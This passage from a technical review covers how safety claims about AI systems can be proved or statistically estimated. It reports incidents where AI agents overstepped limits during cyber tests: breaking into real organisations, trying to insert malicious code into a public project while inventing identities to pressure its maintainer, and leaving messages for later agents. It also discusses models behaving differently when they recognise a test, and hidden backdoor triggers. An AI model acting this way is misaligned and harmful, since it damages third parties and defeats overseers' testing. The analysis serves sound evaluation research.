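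Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. They argue that problems such as epidemics and climate change require so much generality that formal verification is unusable. CSER replies that the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, so developers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are completely unpredictable.

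CSER is right about the logic, but its reply doesn't show that verification will succeed for any powerful system. Some particular questions can't be settled from a given set of axioms, as the 748-state Busy Beaver machine showed. For a large AI system, a more likely obstacle is that a proof exists but is too long or complicated for anyone to find. CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

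Another reply is that real computers have finite memory, so a claim about every state a machine could reach is decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate for one finite environment doesn't cover what a self-modifying system may become. But a program that stays on one computer can't grow beyond that computer's memory. Its code is stored in that memory, so rewriting the code is a change of state, and a check of all the states would cover every future version. Without shortcuts, the number of states would make this check intractable, but it would still be computable. Unless the developer shows that the program can't copy itself to other computers, the claim has to cover those computers too.

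Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They instead propose building systems that people can check, using a finite set of operations proven to be aligned and requiring that every system always halts.

Requiring programs to halt does not by itself make safety decidable. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs some other program for n steps, and does harm if the other program has halted by then. It always halts, and we can check its behaviour for any particular n. But whether it does harm for some n depends on whether the other program ever halts, so no algorithm can settle this for all such programs. A fixed time limit for all inputs does make safety decidable in principle. A program that must halt within a million steps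 can read at most a million symbols of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

Building a system from operations proven safe also requires a proof that they remain safe in combination. Reading a private document and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the document. The designer therefore needs rules for how operations may interact as well as a list of safe ones. This is still more promising than verifying an arbitrary program, because the designer can choose a structure that makes the proof easier.

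### What Hasan's theorem leaves provable

Hasan's paper on Kolmogorov complexity also draws a broad conclusion from a limited theorem. The theorem rules out proofs of "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" for large n, where x is a record of the input, the output and the policy. Hasan concludes in a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity.

The proof of the theorem is essentially Chaitin's, and it doesn't depend on the words "x complies with the policy". The proof would still be valid if we replaced them with "x equals x", but nobody would conclude from it that a complicated string can't be proved equal to itself.

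A policy that requires the first bit of the output to be 0 refutes the corollary. Hasan assumes that compliant cases are common: for some fixed d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the strings of length m comply. This policy satisfies the assumption with d = h + 1, because if we fix the input and the policy, which take up h bits of the record, and the output fills the rest, then 2^(m−h−1) strings of length m comply. Hasan's lemma then implies that compliant cases can be arbitrarily complex, yet a verifier can certify any of them by reading only the first bit of the output.

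For example, a system might output a 0 followed by the results of a million coin tosses. If Shen's rough estimate of Chaitin's limit is right, no standard theory can prove that the output's complexity exceeds 100,000 bits, but anyone can still prove that its first bit is 0.

The same reasoning applies to every policy where an algorithm can check each case. When the algorithm accepts x, the record of its steps is a proof that x complies, and any theory that includes basic arithmetic can reproduce that proof. A complicated case may take longer to read, but it is still provable.

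The corollary is true for some other policies, because no algorithm can check whether a given case complies. Suppose the outputs are programs and the policy is that they must never halt. If a sound theory could prove this for every program that never halts, we could solve the halting problem by running a program and searching for such a proof at the same time. Since that is impossible, some compliant programs must lack a proof. But this difficulty comes from the policy and does not depend on K. To judge whether Hasan's corollary matters for a particular safety claim, an assessor should ask whether an algorithm can check compliance in a single case.

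### Exact verification of neural networks

A neural network with fixed weights and a limited input performs a limited number of operations, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Agarwal points out that this includes deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. Exact verification is possible in principle, but it may require too much computation.

A small network shows why. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it calculates |x₁ − x₂|. One ReLU unit calculates max(0, x₁ − x₂), another calculates max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. The highest output is 1, when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

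Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the calculation with the range of values it could take. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is valid but too high to prove the claim, because the method does not account for the fact that the two units can never both be positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases restores this connection. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the units swap roles and the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so the claim is true.

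Linear bounds also give the exact answer for this network, without splitting. Write z for x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, and max(0, −z) is never above (1 − z)/2. These two lines add up to 1 for every z. Keeping a formula for each bound, and not just a range, preserves some of the information about how the units' values are related. Verifiers such as α-β-CROWN pass such linear bounds through a network layer by layer. In larger networks the bounds usually become too loose, and the verifier then has to split cases as well.

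The number of cases can double with every split, because each ReLU may be on or off. Suppose a larger network adds up 50 copies of |x₁ − x₂|, each with its own pair of inputs. The highest possible output is 50, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 100. Lowering that bound to 50 by splitting requires splitting all 50 pairs, which produces 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Someone who noticed that the pairs don't affect each other could bound each one separately, using only 100 cases.

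Verifiers try to use such structure, and they stop splitting a case as soon as its bound is low enough. But Agarwal cites a result by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether some input violates a simple linear condition is NP-complete, even when the inputs lie within a limited range. Unless P equals NP, no verifier can decide this in polynomial time for every network. As with the search for prompts, one bad input refutes a safety claim, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

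A verifier that runs out of time can still give useful information. For the two-input network, interval arithmetic shows that the highest output is at most 2, and running the network on the input (1, 0) shows that it is at least 1, so the true maximum lies between 1 and 2. Each further split can lower the upper bound and never makes it invalid. However, the bound holds only for the network as the verifier models it. If the verifier assumes exact arithmetic and the chip rounds its results, the claim needs an allowance for rounding.

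Transformers can be even harder to verify than ReLU networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about transformers with "unique hard attention", in which each attention unit reads exactly one position in the text. Verifying even simple properties of these models is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

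The theorem concerns the worst case, and it doesn't apply directly to commercial transformers, which normally combine information from many positions. Großmann argues that alignment has no general solution, but also notes that results of this kind don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. A developer who wants a proof can therefore look for a smaller network, a narrower range of inputs or a simpler property. Each choice limits what the proof covers, and the claim should state those limits.

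### Certificates for single outputs

A developer who can't verify everything a system might do can still check what it does, one output at a time. Jilk describes a "governor", a program that stands between an agent and the equipment it controls. The governor compares each proposed action with a rulebook and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. Jilk expects the governor to be fairly easy to build, and perhaps to prove correct, if an algorithm can apply the rules. The proof would remain valid when the agent learns or the developer changes the agent's code, as long as the governor and the meaning of the agent's actions stay the same.

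Other outputs are too hard to judge directly, but the system could supply a certificate with each one. Suppose an AI writes a program that must never access memory outside its own area. It could also write a formal proof that the program never does, and a proof checker would verify the proof line by line before anyone ran the program. Nobody would need to know how the AI found the proof or whether its intentions were good, because a correct checker would reject an invalid proof.

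This method gives up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an agent could not take a safe action if the proof that the action is safe were too long for the checker. How often this happens affects how useful the system is, but not how safe the certified actions are. Refusing to act must also be safe. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a car travelling at speed has to do something. Jilk therefore requires a rulebook that always leaves the agent at least one permitted action.

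Hasan suggests attaching short cryptographic proofs, which a computer can check quickly even when the computation behind them was long. Such a proof can show that a particular network produced a particular output from a particular input. It can show that the output complies with a policy only if someone has first written the policy as a calculation. The proof does not establish whether the input was accurate, so it has the same weakness as the verified braking controller in Floridi's example.

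Certificates are hardest to provide when an output is a program or a new agent. The governor would then have to check everything the new agent might do, and no algorithm can do this for every possible agent. Jilk suggests that every successor could be required to use the same governor. This would restrict which successors an agent could build, and he is unsure whether an algorithm could always recognise the actions that correctly install the governor. A rule against creating any new program would be easier to enforce, but it would prevent an AI from working as a programmer.

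## Estimating failure rates and information from tests

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe on every input can still test it on a sample of inputs. Tests support claims about how often a system fails under stated conditions, and a short formula gives the number of tests a claim requires. Supporting a claim that failures are as rare as one in a million takes millions of tests. Several newer methods need far fewer, but each relies on an extra assumption.

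### From every input to a rate

Testing a sample of inputs cannot confirm that no input makes an assistant reveal a password, but it can support the weaker claim that an input drawn from a distribution D does so with probability below one in a million. D is a stated rule for drawing inputs at random, such as picking from last month's conversations.

The weaker claim allows some failures. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a million queries a day fails once a day on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure on any given day. The claim also doesn't rule out failure on any particular input. If the assistant has a hidden backdoor triggered by a secret 20-character phrase, its failure rate under D is practically zero, yet anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail every time. And because the claim is tied to D, a change in who uses the assistant can make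 the claim false even if the assistant stays the same.

Chatbots normally pick tokens at random, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. A claim about a failure rate should therefore state how the tester sampled both the prompts and the answers.

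### No failures in n tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each test, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3 per cent, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

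The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test run with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the bound, which would depend on what we believed before testing.

Each failure raises the number of tests needed:

| Failures in n tests | Upper bound on the rate (95 per cent confidence) | Tests needed for a bound of one in a million |
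|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

A system's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for the system to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the system has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, the true rate must be about one in 58 million.

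The formula assumes that the developer fixed n in advance and tested one version. If the developer repairs a failure and tests again, the repaired system is a new one, and the earlier clean tests count only if the developer can argue that the repair didn't make anything else worse. If a developer tests 14 bad versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is better than even. A report should therefore mention the versions that failed.

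The tester must also recognise failures. If an automatic judge misses half of them, the bound doubles. False alarms don't weaken the bound, but someone has to read them. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 produces 3,000 flags in three million tests.

Two papers from 1993 showed how severely this arithmetic limits claims about safety-critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having several teams write the same program and multiplying the failure rates. Multiplying assumes that the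 versions fail independently, but experiments had found that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose we begin with no opinion, so that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the system then passes n tests. The probability that it also passes the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only about one half when n is large. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could strengthen the case but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

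AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because models are easy to copy. A large company could run three million short prompts, but three million hour-long agent runs would take about 340 years of machine time. In either case, a bound of one in a billion requires a thousand times as many tests.

### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran seven models on them, and in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer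 to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2 per cent. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact interval for such a proportion in 1934. Here, the 95 per cent interval runs from 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 10 or more such runs in 122 would be 2.5 per cent. If it were at the upper end, the chance of 10 or fewer would also be 2.5 per cent. The interval is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of the usual bell-curve approximation.

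If the runs were independent, this interval would be strong evidence against a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs lead to unsanctioned action. But "such runs" means runs with these ranges, these prompts and this mix of models. The mix matters a great deal. AISI attributes the incidents to two models, and only one of the 10 runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5:

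| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | Exact 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9 per cent | 10.0 to 36.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9 per cent | 0.1 to 14.9 per cent |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0 per cent | up to 6.6 per cent (one-sided) |

The overall figure of 8.2 per cent is therefore not the rate of any particular model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for more of the runs, the figure would probably have been higher. The last row is weak evidence of good behaviour, since 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of one in 16.

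The interval doesn't apply to commercial products. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it cautions that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, the agent treated the task as unsolvable within the rules because of a mistake in the prompt. The count also mixes serious and minor actions.

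This evaluation attracted attention because something went wrong in it, which also introduces a selection effect. A general rate estimated from the worst of many evaluations will tend to be too high, even if the interval for that evaluation is correct. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which would allow a fairer estimate of the general rate.

### Making rare answers more common

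Ten failures are enough for a usable estimate, but at a failure rate of one in a million, observing ten takes about ten million tests. Importance sampling reduces this number by testing a different system that fails often and correcting for the difference.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to single prompts. They make a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They sample answers from this unsafe version and have a judge mark the harmful ones. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 1 in 5. Its weight is 1/2,000. If 100 of 500 samples are that answer, the weights add up to 1/20. Dividing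 by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's probability.

In tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, and the method generally matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out prompts for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the much smaller estimates the method sometimes returns, such as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

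The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose half of the harmful probability lies in a style of answer that the unsafe version produces only once in 10,000 samples. A run of 500 samples has a 95 per cent chance of missing that style, and the estimate is then about half the true value. The developer could not detect the error from those samples. A safety claim therefore cannot treat the estimate as an upper bound unless the developer can also limit how large the weights might be.

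### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A developer usually wants to know how a model will respond to queries that nobody has tried yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. A test may produce no such answers even though some of its queries have elicitation probabilities of 0.0001 or 0.001. The highest of these probabilities give some indication of what a larger set of queries would contain.

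Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maxima, suggests that under certain conditions the score of the worst query rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7 per cent.

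Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true value, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

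These results are impressive for such small test sets, but a forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as an upper bound. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test set. The method is expected to work for billions of queries, but this could not be checked. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful instructions.

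Angell and colleagues used a related calculation to predict the highest risk among a new set of queries. If a fraction F of queries have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is 1 − Fⁿ. Their predictions were accurate, but the new set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. Both sets consisted of paraphrases of the same 309 requests, and a random split probably put versions of most requests in both. Predicting risk under these conditions is much easier than forecasting it for a new population of users.

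### Estimates from a model's internals

When bad inputs are too hard to find by searching, it may still be possible to estimate their probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but one can estimate the output's probability by treating the scrambled values as random. Wu and Hilton investigated whether a model's activations could support similar estimates.

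They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight formal distributions of inputs, such as random strings of Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token first. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and chose tokens whose probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to rank first even once under direct sampling.

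One of the methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations from n runs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which produces n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from the budget of 65,536 runs. Finally, it counts how many of these would make the model choose the token.

The combination is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². They are uncorrelated, but X = 0 and Y = 1 never occur together. Treating them as independent gives that pair of values a probability of 2/9. It also gives X = 1 and Y = 1 a probability of 2/9 when the true value is 1/3, so assuming independence can make a probability too high or too low.

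In Wu and Hilton's experiments, this method did better than direct sampling but worse than two forms of importance sampling. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the score couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment helped the methods, but a developer wouldn't have the true probabilities needed to make it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the score with one that allows zeros and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. It also proposes a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If one activation in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million. No stage requires observing anything rarer than one in ten. The method needs a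 statistical model of the activations, and errors in that model lead to errors in the estimates.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the newer method was usually more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. There is good reason to prefer overestimates when supporting a safety claim, but this tendency was observed in small transformers and may not hold for other models.

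Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has since pursued a more ambitious idea. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the Center conjectures that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. The Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that such an algorithm would work from a formal description of the structure, which might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim as estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour without a single example of it, and then training the model to lower the estimate.

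*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a first result, a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network without running it on any input. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, both in theory and in experiments. But these networks are untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction. The method is still far from working on trained language models, so it can't yet support a claim about a product.

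### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer may have reasons besides test results to believe a system is reliable. Bayesian statistics can include such reasons, but it normally requires a complete prior (a probability for every possible failure rate), which few assessors could defend. Littlewood, Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only one or two statements about the prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

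Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before testing, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The claim is that it is below 1 in 1,000. Among all priors that fit the assessor's belief, the least favourable puts 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just at the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is most likely to survive the tests. After n clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least

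0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

For n = 1,000 this is 95.7 per cent. About 830 clean tests are enough for 95 per cent, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The same proportions apply to rarer failures. A 90 per cent prior belief in a rate of one in ten million would reduce the number of tests needed from three million to about 830,000.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who was only 50 per cent sure would need about 3,270 clean tests, slightly more than the rule of three requires. For conventional software, the belief might rest on a simple design, a careful development process or a partial proof. For a large language model, 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of one in ten million is hard to justify, since nobody designed its behaviour line by line. For now, the method is more useful for showing how much a claim depends on prior belief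 than for avoiding tests.

### When testing differs from use

All these estimates apply to the conditions of testing, but they can sometimes be used to bound the failure rate in use. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing, because each input's contribution to the rate grows by at most a factor of w. With w = 1,000, a bound of one in a million in testing becomes a bound of one in 1,000 in use. If some input can occur in use but never in testing, w is infinite and this method gives no bound.

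Wu and Hilton therefore suggest a test distribution broad enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model might receive. However, this makes the failures that testing must rule out even rarer. With w = 1,000, showing that the failure rate in use is below one in a million requires showing that the rate in testing is below one in a billion, which takes three billion tests without a failure.

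A measured failure rate depends as much on the agent's opportunities to fail as on the inputs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about 2 in 100,000, nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's 10 in 122. But Anthropic's runs were supposed to have no internet access, and the models reached the internet only because an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. Most of the runs presumably gave the models no way to do this, so they provide little evidence of what the models would have done with access. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent could have reached a real target.

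### Users who choose their inputs

Attackers break the assumption of a fixed distribution by searching for inputs that cause failures. Even ordinary rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst paraphrase it was 19 per cent. Someone who sent that paraphrase ten times would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

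A tester can estimate how often an attack method succeeds by sampling attacks from it, but the estimate won't cover new methods that attackers invent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and say they didn't study such changes.

### Dependent trials

The bound from the rule of three depends on the number of independent tests. Running 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each gives three million tests but only 3,000 independent choices of prompt. If the model answers a given prompt in nearly the same way every time, the bound on the failure rate for new prompts is about one in 1,000, not one in a million.

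AISI's runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One run could therefore make misconduct in another more likely. AISI also reports that most of the 19 separate actions it catalogued came from a single sustained line of activity.

Suppose the runs fell into groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same group. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 122 runs would carry about as much information as 41 independent ones. Three incidents in 41 runs give an interval of 1.5 to 19.9 per cent, instead of the original 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. The group size and correlation are invented, because AISI's summary doesn't contain the details needed to estimate them, but the original interval is almost certainly too narrow.

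### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test. Suppose it correctly identifies 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but fails with probability q whenever it classifies a situation as real. The failure rate in testing is then 0.01 × q. Three million clean tests show that this rate is below one in a million, so q could be as high as one in 10,000. If the model identifies every test, even a billion clean tests put no limit on q.

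Evidence from 2026 shows that the error can also go in the other direction. Help Net Security reports that the three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. If a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake, tests may overstate how often it would misbehave in use. AISI describes its evidence on what the agents believed as mixed.

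An assessor therefore can't correct a test result by adding a margin in one direction. More tests of the same kind don't help either, because the model may recognise those too. Data from real use would avoid the problem, but it is only available after release. Before then, assessors can make tests hard to distinguish from real use and measure how often the model can tell them apart. The claim then depends on that measurement, which may miss cases where the model recognises a test without giving any sign of it.

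### Entropy from samples

Rare events cause a similar problem for estimates of information. Entropy is easy to calculate from known probabilities, but estimates from sample frequencies tend to be too low. For example, a source that picks one of a million messages with equal probability has an entropy of about 19.9 bits. A sample of 1,000 messages contains at most 1,000 different ones, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

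Without further assumptions, samples can't give a useful upper bound on entropy. Suppose a system prints "OK" 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise prints a random string of 100,000 bits. The rare strings contribute 100 bits to the entropy. But a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing only "OK", in which case the entropy estimated from the observed frequencies is zero. Longer random strings would make the true entropy as large as we like without changing that sample. If the system is known to have at most k possible outputs, however, its entropy is at most log₂ k bits.

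Access to a language model's weights helps much more. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so we can calculate the entropy of that one choice exactly. The entropy of a whole answer is a sum over an enormous number of possible answers, but we can estimate it by sampling answers from the model, because it equals the average total of the next-token entropies along each answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 16 tokens, each total lies between 0 and 266 bits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then shows that 10,000 sampled answers determine the entropy to within 3.6 bits with 95 per cent confidence. The sampled answers would not give this guarantee without the next-token probabilities.

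### Mutual information from samples

McAllester and Stratos's limit on mutual information, described earlier, follows from a limit on estimating entropy. Suppose a source repeatedly picks an item from a hidden list of ten trillion. A million picks have only about a 5 per cent chance of including the same item twice, so they look just like picks from a far longer list, and no method can use them to show that the list is longer than about ten trillion. The entropy of a list that long is about 30 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A variable's mutual information with an exact copy of itself equals its entropy, so the same ceiling applies to mutual information.

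In general, N samples are likely to show a repeat only if the list has fewer than roughly N² items, and the logarithm of N² is 2 ln N, the main term of the limit. Because ln N grows slowly (about 14 for a million samples), a lower bound of 100 nats would need more than 10²⁰ samples.

The limit only affects large values of mutual information. Many safety questions involve variables with few categories, for which sampling can give good upper and lower bounds. If a monitor gives a yes-or-no warning about whether an action is harmful, the mutual information between warning and harm can't exceed 1 bit. An assessor can estimate the probabilities of the four combinations of warning and harm from samples and use them to calculate bounds on the mutual information.

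Mutual information is an average, so it can be tiny even when a rare event matters a great deal. If one action in a million is harmful, the harm variable has an entropy of only about 0.00002 bits, and that is all that separates a perfect monitor's mutual information with harm from a useless monitor's, which is zero. A developer claiming that such a monitor works would do better to report the proportion of harmful actions it catches, with an exact confidence interval, and its false alarm rate.

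## Bayesian beliefs, bounds on harm and uncertainty scores

Tests measure how often a system fails under stated conditions, but someone deciding whether to let an AI agent act needs the probability that this action will cause harm, given everything observed so far. In Bayesian statistics, that probability comes from a posterior distribution. It is rarely practical to compute exactly, and for some models no algorithm can compute it.

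### The posterior as an ideal

Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis h a posterior probability after evidence D:

P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

To predict harm, we average the probability of harm over all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. The posterior uses all of the evidence and otherwise depends only on the prior and the hypotheses. It can still be badly wrong if the prior is poor or the true hypothesis isn't among those considered.

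With a prior over all programs, such as the universal prior, predictions are only limit computable. A finite list of hypotheses avoids this problem, but the sum over the list may be far too long to compute. If each hypothesis settles 100 yes-or-no facts about a system, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible hypotheses, or about 10³⁰.

A posterior can be infeasible to compute even when the probability model is simple. Suppose a developer picks a secret trigger phrase at random, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and publishes only the result. An auditor can write the whole probability model in one line, but finding the phrases with a posterior above zero would require reversing the function.

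### A computable model with an incomputable posterior

Probabilistic programming languages let a user describe almost any random process and then ask for probabilities given some observation. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves that no single algorithm, however slow, can answer all such questions. It constructs two random quantities whose joint distribution is computable even though the distribution of one given the other is not.

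The construction encodes the halting problem in the digits of a number. It picks a program at random from a numbered list, giving program 0 a probability of 0.8, program 1 a probability of 0.16, and so on, dividing by five each time. It then runs the program and writes the binary digits of a number x, one per step. Each digit comes from a fair coin, except that if the program halts, the digit at that step comes from a coin that favours 0 by two to one. Anyone can generate x to any precision, because each digit requires finitely many steps.

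Suppose we see x and want the probability that it came from program 1. A program that never stops makes all values of x equally likely. A program that stops makes x either 4/3 or 2/3 as likely as that, depending on the digit at the stopping step. Suppose we also know that program 0 never stops. Before we see x, program 1 is 0.2 times as probable as program 0. Afterwards the ratio is still 0.2 if program 1 never stops, but about 0.27 or 0.13 if it does. Knowing the ratio to two decimal places would therefore tell us whether program 1 stops. The same method would work for every other program on the list, but no algorithm can determine which of them stop.

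The posterior is still limit computable, because we can run every program for longer and longer and assume that those still running never stop. For a smoother version of the construction, Ackerman and colleagues proved that the conditional probability is neither upper nor lower semicomputable, so in general a finite computation can't confirm that it is above t or that it is below t.

The posterior becomes computable if we see x plus an independent random error whose probability density is bounded and computable, because Bayes' rule then needs only the density of the error. In the example, an error of about 0.001 hides every binary digit after roughly the tenth. We no longer have to find out whether a program stops at step one million, because the answer makes no noticeable difference.

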